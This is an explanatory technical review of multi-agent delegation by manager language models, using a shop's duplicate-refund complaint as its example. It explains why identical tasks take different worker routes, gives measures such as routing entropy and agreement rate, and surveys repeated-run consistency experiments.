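# Task delegation by manager language models: why identical tasks take different routes, and how delegation can be audited

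## How a manager model hands work to workers, and what can differ between runs

Some AI systems use several language models for one task. In a common arrangement, a manager model splits the task into parts, assigns them to worker agents and combines their results. Developers also call the manager an orchestrator, a supervisor or a lead agent, and the workers subagents. Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this pattern.

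A manager model chooses which worker gets a task afresh each time, as part of the text it generates, whereas in an ordinary program a developer specifies in advance which component handles which input. The same task submitted twice may therefore go to two different workers, or to the same worker with different instructions. A run is one execution of the system from start to finish, and its route is the sequence of assignments, or delegations, that the manager makes.

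Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her card statement shows two charges of $80 for one order, and she wants her money back. The shop's manager model can call on three workers. The billing worker can look up invoices and issue refunds. The fraud worker can view payment and login history and freeze an account. The general support worker can search the help pages and draft replies, but it cannot move money. Any of them would be a defensible choice, because the second charge may be a bookkeeping error, fraud, or a temporary hold that will disappear in a few days and needs only a polite explanation.

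### One run, step by step

The manager starts with the complaint and a list of workers, each with a short description. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a worker is a small text file with a name, a description and standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude chooses a worker based on the wording of the request, the workers' descriptions and whatever else is in the conversation. Anthropic advises developers who want more delegation to include "use proactively" in the description, so a company that added those words to the fraud worker's description would probably send it more complaints without changing any routing code.

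Next the manager decides whether to delegate. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how a lead agent may do some subtasks itself and dispatch the rest. A manager that can look up orders might settle the complaint without calling a worker.

If the manager delegates, it has to split the task. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) models this as work on a graph whose nodes are tasks and whose arrows show which task must wait for which. The manager can add a task, break one up, link two, inspect a task's output, or use AssignTask(T, W) to give task T to worker W. For the complaint, the graph might have three nodes: establish whether both charges went through, check whether a stranger used the card, and write to the customer.

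The manager sends the worker a brief with each assignment, containing instructions and context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematics as computer-checkable proofs, lists in unusual detail what the manager sets at this point: the worker's role, its instructions, the background notes it starts with (such as statements already known to be false), the files it may edit, the files it should only read, and the class of model it runs on. The worker receives none of the manager's own conversation. Anthropic gives the same warning to developers who use its Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents. The brief is the only channel from manager to worker, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision that the worker needs. For example, if the manager leaves out that the customer denies a second purchase,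 the fraud worker will not have that information.

When the worker's final message comes back, the manager chooses its next step. If the fraud worker reports no strange logins, for example, the manager may pass the complaint to billing, ask for a second look, or write to the customer and close the case. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a design for research and reasoning tasks, the manager has three options each time: dispatch workers, wait for progress, or finish. In *APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026), the manager alternates between rounds of planning and rounds in which the workers execute. It may also list the outputs that must exist before the task counts as complete, and the software checks that list against the actual state of the system to prevent an early stop.

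Masters and colleagues express the whole loop as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given everything the manager has observed so far. Two runs can diverge at any step where no action has probability one. Once a worker returns different results in the two runs, the manager's later choices are based on different histories.

### The choice is a tool call

A language model acts on the world outside it by writing a structured request, a tool call, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. Delegation uses this channel too. Claude Code has a single tool for it, named Agent, and the manager fills in which worker it wants. For the complaint the call would look roughly like this:

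```
Agent(
  subagent_type = "fraud",
  prompt = "A customer reports two charges of $80 for one order.
            Check whether anyone else has used the card."
)
```

The first argument alone determines which worker starts. If the manager had generated "billing" there, a worker with different instructions and capabilities would have started.

OpenAI's kit for building agents gives each worker its own tool. A worker called Refund Agent appears to the model as transfer_to_refund_agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that a developer with several possible destinations registers one tool for each and lets the model choose. The model can attach a short note to the call. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent sends a customer to the refund agent with the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high", which closely resembles the complaint above. The note doesn't affect where the customer goes, because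 the chosen tool determines the destination.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes handoffs from "agents as tools". In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and writes the next reply, while with agents as tools, the first agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the answer. Strictly speaking, only an agent that keeps this responsibility is a manager, because only it combines the results. But the model picks a destination in much the same way in both cases, so evidence about handoffs is relevant to how managers choose workers. It is less relevant to the briefs managers write, because a handoff passes on the whole conversation by default, while an ordinary Claude worker gets what the manager wrote for it.

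### Five things that can differ

Two runs of the refund complaint can come apart in five respects.

| What can differ | In one run | In another run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | The manager looks up the order and answers the customer itself | The manager calls a worker |
| To whom | Billing | Fraud |
| In what order | Fraud check, then refund | Refund, then fraud check |
| With what brief | "Refund the duplicate charge of $80" | "Find out whether the second charge is genuine" |
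| With how many workers | One | All three at once |

These should be kept separate because fixing one does not fix the others. In Claude Code, if a user names a worker in an ordinary sentence, Claude still decides whether to delegate. (An older Anthropic guide describes naming the worker as a guarantee, but the newer documentation makes a weaker claim.) An @-mention does determine which worker gets that task, but the message still goes to Claude, which writes the brief.

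*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in its benchmark of 166 office and research tasks. Each task is annotated with a reference plan that specifies when to send out a wave of workers (a group that runs at the same time), which types to use and which subtask each worker should get. Under these plans, the manager should do 77 of the tasks alone and call workers for the other 89. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 on which it calls no workers, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it calls any, not counting workers that only plan. Both rates compare the manager's choices with a reference answer and don't measure whether it makes the same choices on repeated runs. For example, a manager that sends every trivial question to a worker is consistent, but it over-delegates every time.

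Order can matter as much as the choice of worker. If billing goes first, the shop pays out $80 before anyone checks whether the card was stolen.

The number of workers varies widely. The software that Ding and colleagues used can run up to 128 workers at once. Rose and colleagues allow for thousands. Their manager writes one template with blanks, and the system fills the blanks from a table of data, making one worker's task per record. A small change in how the manager divides the data can greatly change the number of workers.

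Differences in the brief are the easiest to overlook, because two runs that use the same workers look identical in a log that lists only the workers' names. Such a log also omits the model each worker runs on. Claude can name a model when it starts a worker, and that choice normally overrides the one in the worker's own file, so a worker called "billing" may run on different models on Monday and Tuesday with the same instructions.

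### Fixed workflows and trained routers

Much of the software that sends tasks to language models has no manager in this sense. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths written by a developer, from agents, which direct their own process. One of its workflows is routing, which a customer service desk might use to separate refund requests from general questions and technical support. A language model may well do the sorting, and it may sort the same complaint differently on two occasions. But the developer has written the branches, the order of the steps and most of the instructions, so much less can vary between runs.

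The labels don't reliably show how fixed a system's route is. The same article classes the manager-and-workers pattern as a workflow, even though a central model works out the subtasks, and recommends it when nobody can predict the subtasks. Anthropic's later guide recommends the pattern when the sequence of steps is known in advance. A system that its makers call an orchestrator may therefore have a free route or a nearly fixed one. Checking whether the choice of route happens in the code or in the model's output shows which it is.

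Some systems take only part of the decision away from the model. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, use a formula to decide, before any work starts, whether one agent or several should handle a query. The score is

C(q) = w₁f₁(q) + w₂f₂(q) + … + w₅f₅(q),

on a scale from 0 to 10. The five factors are length, number of requirements, breadth of subject, tools needed and depth of reasoning, with weights of 0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The system estimates them from word counts and keywords. A complaint of forty words gets 4 for length, which adds 0.6 to the total. Below a set threshold the query stays with a single agent. As the score depends on nothing but the text, the same complaint gets the same verdict every time, at least on the question of whether to split it up.

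A trained router does a narrower job than a manager model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, treats the router as a separate layer that selects the most suitable model from a pool for a given query. The usual purpose is to save money. *RouteLLM* (2024) trained routers on records of which answers people preferred and more than halved costs on popular benchmarks with little loss of quality. Such a router would send the whole refund complaint to a cheap model or an expensive one, without splitting it, writing a brief or combining results.

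The distinction between routers and managers has become less clear. *LLMRouter* (2026) puts a router inside a multi-agent system, where it picks the model for each agent's call. *RouteWeaver* (2026) trains one policy that can pick a single model or several in turn. The policy can also do most of a manager's job by selecting workers, giving them roles and specifying which of them must wait for others. Still, most results on routers concern only the choice of destination, one of the five respects in the table, and come from systems trained only to make that choice. Applying these results to a general-purpose model acting as manager is an inference.

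### Where the pattern comes from

Programs delegated work to one another long before language models existed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the 1980 Contract Net Protocol as one forerunner. In that protocol, one agent announces a task, others bid for it according to their capabilities, and the announcer picks a bidder. Another forerunner is feudal reinforcement learning, revived in 2017 as FeUdal Networks, in which a "Manager" infrequently sets abstract goals and a "Worker" pursues them. The Manager can therefore learn which goals to set without mastering the individual actions. The language-model managers described above don't use bids and instead rely on the description a developer wrote, whether or not it is accurate.

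### Why overseers need to know who will do the work

The number of possible routes makes testing harder. Suppose the shop's manager calls each of its three workers at most once, and only one at a time. It can call nobody (one route), one worker (three routes), two in some order (six) or all three in some order (six). That makes sixteen routes, even without counting differences in the briefs. A tester who has watched billing handle the complaint correctly has tested only one of them.

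The same openness makes faults harder to trace. If the shop pays a refund it should not have paid, the cause may be a mistake by the billing worker, a brief that left out a fact, or the manager's decision to call billing at all. Anthropic observes that critical details are often lost after several exchanges through the manager. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation between AI agents is currently too opaque for robust oversight, and that this opacity obscures the difference between incompetence and malice.

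Access rights also depend on the route. A worker in Claude Code has its own tools and permissions, so the manager's choice of worker affects what the system can do next. In the shop, only the billing worker can pay out money and only the fraud worker can freeze an account. An administrator who can't tell which of them will get a complaint has to plan for both actions. The worker's name alone doesn't fully determine its access, because Anthropic gives a worker fewer built-in tools when it runs in the background than when the manager waits for it. Workers can also start their own workers, down to a set depth.

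According to Tomašev and colleagues, delegation hands over authority and responsibility along with the work, and when roles are vague, responsibility spreads until it is unclear who is to blame. The arrangement Masters and colleagues have in mind makes this problem worse, because people control the high-level goals while the manager handles the operation from moment to moment without asking them. If the fraud worker freezes the account of a customer who only wanted her $80 back, the person in charge of complaints at the shop will not have approved that step, and may not have known that a refund request could lead to it.

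## Theory: why the same task can take different routes

The shop's manager can send the same refund complaint to different workers for four reasons. The software that picks each word of the manager's output may draw at random. The server may compute slightly different numbers for the same text, depending on what else it is processing. The manager's input may differ because a worker or a database has returned something new. And the company that supplies the model may have switched to another version. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts such causes by the layer of the system where they arise, because a fix at one layer doesn't remove the causes at the others.

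A manager is strictly non-deterministic if it can behave differently on the same input and settings. Of the four causes, only random draws and server arithmetic make it non-deterministic in this sense, because new material changes the input and a new version changes the model. But an overseer who sees only that a complaint went to billing on Monday and an identical one went to fraud on Tuesday can't tell which of the four caused the difference.

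### Random draws

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A small T widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and a large T narrows the gaps. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just picks the highest-scoring token.

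Hydari and Iqbal work through a case similar to the shop's. A support agent in a refund dispute has four possible next steps, with invented scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
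| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, even when looking up the order is clearly the most likely step, the agent does something else in more than a third of runs. Some systems also remove the least likely steps before sampling. If the software kept only the two most likely steps, the agent could never deny the request outright, but it would still escalate about 24% of the time.

A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in a manager's tool call it can start a different worker, after which the two runs diverge further.

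The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling is therefore repeatable in principle. Two copies of a model that start with the same text and generator state compute the same probabilities, draw the same token, add it to the text, and repeat these steps until the output is complete. This requires the same text to produce the same scores each time, which commercial services don't promise. Some let users set a seed but describe repeatability as best effort.

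A developer who doesn't change the temperature usually gets sampled output. According to Anthropic's reference page *Method*, the setting defaults to 1.0, and results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 1.0 as most providers' default. Lowering the temperature can make results more consistent. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a test of clinical agents, the orders placed varied more at higher temperatures for both models. But developers can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and ignores any value a developer sends.

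### Rounding at temperature zero

With the temperature at zero, the same scores always give the same token, but the scores themselves can change. Computers store them as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Each addition may therefore round the result, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

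Engineers at Thinking Machines attribute the changing order of additions to batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and to stay fast, its graphics processor divides up sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the shop's manager may compute slightly different scores for the same complaint at noon and at midnight, although nobody at the shop has changed anything. Engineers often blamed the processor's many cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same bits every time.

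Thinking Machines tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the processor's routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. With the new routines, a separate job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

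Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) saw the same long agreement followed by a sudden split. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a shared server under load, and compared the outputs token by token. Hundreds of tokens commonly matched before the first difference. After that, most outputs had almost no matching stretches, because every later token depended on the changed one.

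Rounding changes a choice only where two tokens are nearly tied. If a manager gives billing a probability of 0.7 and fraud 0.2 at temperature 1, their scores differ by ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Rounding usually shifts scores only slightly, so it would rarely change the worker's name directly. It is more likely to change the reasoning that many models write before they act, where near-ties between harmless phrases are common and each phrase makes the model slightly more likely to choose one worker or another.

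*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same programming agent at temperature zero. The task was to change a class in Django, a web framework. The agent's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, after which it proposed searching for the class in one run and checking the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. For another model, temperature zero moved the median point at which runs first differed from token 5 to token 56, a small delay in a long run.

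Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. The second model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at zero, with the same surrounding software. A third model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both settings. At temperature zero, a manager whose most likely choice is the wrong worker would pick that worker almost every time.

Other properties of a server besides batch size also affect the arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their specialised parts, the parts a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change outputs, especially in models that reason at length.

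In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard than batch invariance. They call a system deterministic if, with the model and configuration fixed, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random generator always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. They tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, none of the two programs' four configurations passed all the tests of any one kind. In one vLLM configuration, scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in 11 of 14 comparisons between a prompt read afresh and one partly reused from the server's cache. Managers probably encounter the cache problem often, since they reread a growing conversation before every choice. But a mismatch in the scores doesn't always change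 a token, so these counts overstate how often an output would differ.

Qin and colleagues built a server whose outputs matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, and they support this with computer-checked proofs. Such servers are slower, however. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed SGLang's deterministic mode, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415. A shop that rents its model from a provider depends on that provider to accept the slowdown.

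### New replies, new records and new models

Even if the provider does accept it and the manager always makes the same choice from the same text, the text will still change because it includes reports from workers and tools. Hydari and Iqbal point out that these reports depend on the state of the outside world at the time. For example, the payment records show two $80 charges on Monday. By Thursday the bank has dropped the second one, which was a temporary hold, and the billing worker reports a single charge. The manager is right to ask for a refund on Monday and a polite explanation on Thursday.

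Workers add variation of their own because they are usually language models too. A fraud worker given the same login history twice may write "no strange logins" the first time and mention a new phone the second. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make each choice of worker depend on the context, meaning the user's request and every reply so far, much as Masters and colleagues do. Each reply is therefore another chance for the contexts of two runs to differ.

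The software around the manager can change the text as well. It may retrieve a different help page, carry over a note from an earlier conversation, list a worker that someone added last week, or retry after a lookup times out. Researchers separate these effects from the model's own variation by keeping that software's behavior fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining differences between runs come from the model. The shop could do the same in testing by replaying stored worker replies, but not with live customers.

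A provider can also update the model or change the system that runs it. Hydari and Iqbal list this among the reasons why temperature zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable route, but don't measure how often it happens. Unlike sampling, such a change would show up over time. Runs on the same afternoon would agree about as often as before, but the share going to fraud might rise from 20% in May to 45% in June. Switching models can also undo a precaution. If the shop had set its temperature to zero and then moved to Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, its requests would still have gone through, but the setting would have been ignored.

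### Measuring the spread of routes

Two numbers describe how widely a manager's choices spread over its workers. Routing entropy, which Zhu and colleagues use for managers, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing worker i. The unit is the bit. A manager that always picks the same worker has an entropy of zero, one that tosses a fair coin between two workers has 1 bit, and one that spreads its choices evenly over three has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

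The agreement rate is the probability that two independent runs make the same choice:

A = Σ pᵢ²

Both runs choose worker i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, and the sum covers every worker on which they could agree.

Suppose the shop's manager sends the complaint to billing with probability 0.7, to fraud with 0.2 and to general support with 0.1. Then

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

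A = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

So a manager with a clear favourite makes the same choice twice only 54% of the time. If a task needs five independent choices of this kind, the probability that two runs take the same route throughout is 0.54⁵, or about 4.6%.

If the worker's name were a single token, halving the temperature would square each probability and rescale the results, giving about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy would fall to about 0.51 bits and the agreement rate would rise to 83%. The rate of agreement on all of five choices would still be only 39%.

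The two measures can rank managers differently. A manager that uses only two workers, with probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.36, also has an agreement rate of 54%, but its entropy is 0.94 bits. Entropy gives more weight to rare choices, which suits an overseer who worries about the occasional frozen account. The agreement rate is easier to explain to someone who wants to know whether a test result will repeat.

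In the Feynman experiment, two runs usually agree on a single token but rarely on the complete text. At the token where the texts first split, two runs agree with probability 0.992² + 0.008², or 98.4%. The most common complete text appeared 78 times in 1,000. The chance that two runs match can't exceed the probability of the most common outcome, so two complete texts agree at most about 8% of the time.

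When a manager model reasons before it delegates, we can estimate its routing probabilities by running the same task repeatedly and counting how often it chooses each worker. Using the probabilities of the token that names the worker would usually make the manager look too predictable, because they depend on the reasoning already written in that run. After 200 words of argument about a possible fraud, the name "fraud" may be almost certain, although another run would have argued for billing. On average, the entropy of the choice given the reasoning is no greater than its entropy over whole runs.

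Both numbers ignore differences in the brief. Neither measures quality, either: sending every fraud case to general support would score perfectly on both.

### Why independence is an assumption

The 4.6% figure assumes that the manager's five choices are independent. In practice, each choice affects later ones because it becomes part of their context. If the fraud worker goes first and finds a stolen card, the probabilities for the manager's second step are unlikely to stay the same.

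If the choices depend on each other, the rate of full matches can be higher or lower than 4.6%. If the first choice determines the other four, two runs that agree on it agree throughout, and the rate is 54%. This is the maximum, since a full match requires a match on the first choice. The rate falls below 4.6% if the manager becomes less certain as it goes along. If later choices were spread evenly over the three workers, the rate would be 0.54 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.7%. Growing uncertainty is plausible, because the curve that Zhu and colleagues fit to managers' entropy includes a term that rises as the context accumulates.

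The 4.6% figure illustrates how quickly modest uncertainty can add up, but it isn't a forecast for any particular system. To find the real figure for a system, a developer has to compare whole routes over repeated runs.

### How many tests a rare route needs

If the manager takes some route with probability p, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, a tester needs

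1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, that is, n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing a route that the manager takes 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs. Ten runs would miss it about 60% of the time. A route taken 1% of the time needs 299 runs. A tester who stopped at 59 would quite likely miss that route, but customers of a shop with 10,000 such complaints a month would encounter it about 100 times in the first month.

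Seeing a route once is also not enough to test it. In 59 runs, a route with a 5% probability occurs about three times on average, too few to distinguish a worker that fails one time in five from one that never fails. The calculation applies only to one complaint in one wording, and all the probabilities may change if the customer writes "stolen" instead of "wrong".

The 59 runs must be independent of one another, and each route must be as likely in them as in real use. Runs sent within one quiet hour share a model version, a state of the payment records and perhaps a similar server load, so they may miss a route that the manager takes only after an update or when a lookup times out. Spreading the runs over several days varies the load and the records, but it can't cover later model updates. This is one reason some engineers prefer to set the route in code instead of letting the model choose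 it.

### Does a less predictable route lower quality?

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, extends entropy from one choice to a whole workflow and argues that it has a price. His process entropy is

H(W) = H(routing) + H(tool calls) + H(timing).

Each term is a sum over the points in the workflow where an agent acts. Routing entropy measures uncertainty about where the work goes next, tool-call entropy about the sequence of tools an agent uses, and timing entropy about the intervals between events. The refund manager's choice adds 1.16 bits to the routing term. If the billing worker then starts with the invoice half the time and the bank record the other half, that adds 1 bit to the tool-call term. Adding the terms also assumes that decisions at different points are independent once the input is fixed.

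Azevedo's claim is that

quality ≥ C − λH(W)

where C is the highest quality the workflow can reach with its present workers and reviewers, and λ is the loss for each bit. His reason is that reviewers have limited time. On a known route they can concentrate on the weak points, but on an uncertain one they have to prepare for every possibility. In his simulations λ is about 0.02. A workflow with a ceiling of 0.80 and a required quality of 0.50 would then have room for 15 bits. On the same figures, five refund choices at 1.16 bits each would cost about 12 percentage points.

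Azevedo labels his results by how firmly he has established them, and the claim about entropy isn't among the firmest.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A limit on how much reliable information can pass through a worker when a reviewer checks a fixed share of tasks at random and logs each check | Proved, under the model's assumptions |
| The gap between a worker's own success and its success after review | Derived for outcomes that are simply right or wrong |
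| A quality loss of about λ per bit of process entropy | Local approximation around one way of working |
| λ of about 0.02 per bit | Simulation only |

The simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, so it can show that the algebra is consistent but not that real workflows behave this way. Azevedo acknowledges this and calls the experiments internal checks. He also applies the formula to a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items and 2.3 bits of entropy. The formula gives a loss of 0.046, but nobody compared this figure with an observed loss.

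As written, the inequality sets a lower bound on quality, which can fall no more than λH(W) below the ceiling. An unpredictable workflow might therefore lose no quality, so the inequality doesn't establish the penalty for complexity that Azevedo takes it to show.

The other difficulty is that the derivation treats the randomness of the route as unrelated to the content of the task, whereas a manager is supposed to choose a worker that suits the task. Suppose 70% of complaints are billing errors, 20% are fraud and 10% need only an explanation, and the manager sends every one to the right worker. The entropy of the shop's log would still be 1.16 bits, yet the route for any single complaint would be certain, and forcing all complaints down one path would make the service worse. High entropy in a log therefore can't count against a manager until somebody has separated variation between tasks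 from variation on the same task. Variation on the same task plausibly lowers quality, because it is harder to prepare for, but Azevedo's work doesn't establish this for real systems.

### How review hides weak workers

Even an overseer who knows the route may misjudge the workers on it. Azevedo calls the problem masking. If a worker succeeds at a rate r, and a reviewer checks everything and repairs a share c of the errors, the success rate after review is

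r + (1 − r) × c.

In his example r is 0.667 and c is 0.70, which gives 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90. Anyone who looks only at finished work sees a worker that is right nine times in ten, when it is right two times in three. (The 0.667 is itself a cautious estimate. Azevedo starts from a worker with a true success rate of 0.80 and lets old evidence fade towards zero. Had it faded towards one half, the estimate would have been 0.75.)

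A manager often acts as the reviewer, since it reads each worker's report and can ask for a second attempt before it answers the customer. Good final answers are therefore weak evidence that it chose a good worker. Suppose the billing worker handles a certain complaint correctly 90% of the time and the fraud worker 66.7% of the time. If the manager's review corrects 70% of each worker's errors, customers get correct answers 97% of the time from the billing route and 90% from the fraud route, so the gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. In general, if review corrects the same share c of errors on both routes, it multiplies the difference between them by 1 − c. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that granted agents freedom based on corrected results granted 36% too much.

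A worker's raw accuracy can be calculated from the corrected accuracy only if the reviewer's catch rate is known, and small errors in the catch rate change the result a great deal. A corrected accuracy of 0.90 implies a raw accuracy of 0.75 if the reviewer catches 60% of errors, 0.667 if 70%, and 0.50 if 80%. A shop that keeps only the final answers can't tell which of these raw accuracies a worker has.

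## Repeated-run experiments: does the same system act the same way twice?

Theory explains how two runs of the same task can differ, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do. Researchers give a system the same task several times without changing anything and compare the traces, which are the recorded steps of each run. Most of these experiments test either a single agent that chooses tools or a group of agents that work in a fixed order. Neither setup has a manager that picks its own workers, so the results apply to delegation only by analogy.

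Two runs can match in outcome or in process. In the shop, the outcome is what happens to the customer, such as an $80 refund. The process consists of the workers the manager called, the briefs it wrote and the reports it got back. If one run checks for fraud before paying the refund and another pays it at once, they match in outcome but not in process.

### The same tools with different details

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Abel Yagubyan tested six models from 2024 or 2025 on 19 office tasks. One task was to find an email from a client, look up a colleague and schedule a meeting. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did each task ten times with simulated tools at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 traces.

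Yagubyan used two measures. Tool-sequence similarity looks only at the names of the tools and their order. For two runs it is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer sequence)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of names that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. If one run looks up an order, checks the payments and sends an email, and another run skips the payments, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and a task's score is the average over them.

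Argument consistency measures how closely two runs match in the argument values the agent gave each tool. The score at each step is the number of values the two runs share divided by the number of distinct values that appear in either. If both runs send an email with the same recipient and subject but different text, they share two of four distinct values (the recipient, the subject and the two texts), so the step scores 0.5.

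Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents choose the same tools in the same order fairly reliably but vary in how they use them. The final replies to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from the way Yagubyan calculated the scores. Argument consistency compares the first step of one run with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose one run calls tools A, B and C, and another skips A but calls B and C with exactly the same settings. Their tool-sequence similarity is 0.67, but their argument consistency is zero, because the method compares A with B and B with C. Yagubyan lists this among the study's limitations. Settings plausibly still vary more than the choice of tool, but the two scores can't be used to measure how much more.

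Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on these tasks and 0.89 on the others, while argument consistency was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the others. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify the task before they switch models. This advice is sounder for arguments than for the choice of tools, because he found a significant difference between models only in the choice of tools. On the vague tasks, Llama's tool-sequence similarity was 0.54, while every other model stayed above 0.80. The refund complaint resembles the vague tasks, since a manager could reasonably choose any of three workers.

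When two runs differed, the first difference occurred in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests a low-overhead monitor that compares an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. But even his hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. Bjarnason and colleagues provide better evidence that runs split early, because their programming agents worked for much longer and often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

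### Are consistent agents more often right?

Yagubyan also found that a model's runs on a task were more often correct when its tool sequences were similar from run to run. When similarity was 0.90 or more, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. His text describes this as a split at the median, but a chart gives almost the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds, so the exact gap is uncertain. Argument consistency had no detectable relation to correctness, and he calls variation in arguments benign.

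These are correlations, and a difficult task could make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. The scoring also creates part of the correlation. A run had to call every tool the task required to count as correct, so a run that left one out counted as wrong and also lowered the similarity score.

Yagubyan cites an earlier experiment, since revised, that better separates consistency from difficulty. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text. Each model could search for documents, retrieve one, or finish with an answer. Each answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

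Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the model used at most two sequences and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Mehta then grouped the questions by how often the four models answered them correctly. Among the easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent behaviour shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama, and it disappeared for Claude. So difficulty explains much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy, though apparently not all of it.

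Agents that behave consistently can still give wrong answers. On the hardest questions, models kept to one or two sequences in 61 cases, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "and" instead of "&", but the rest were errors. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's.

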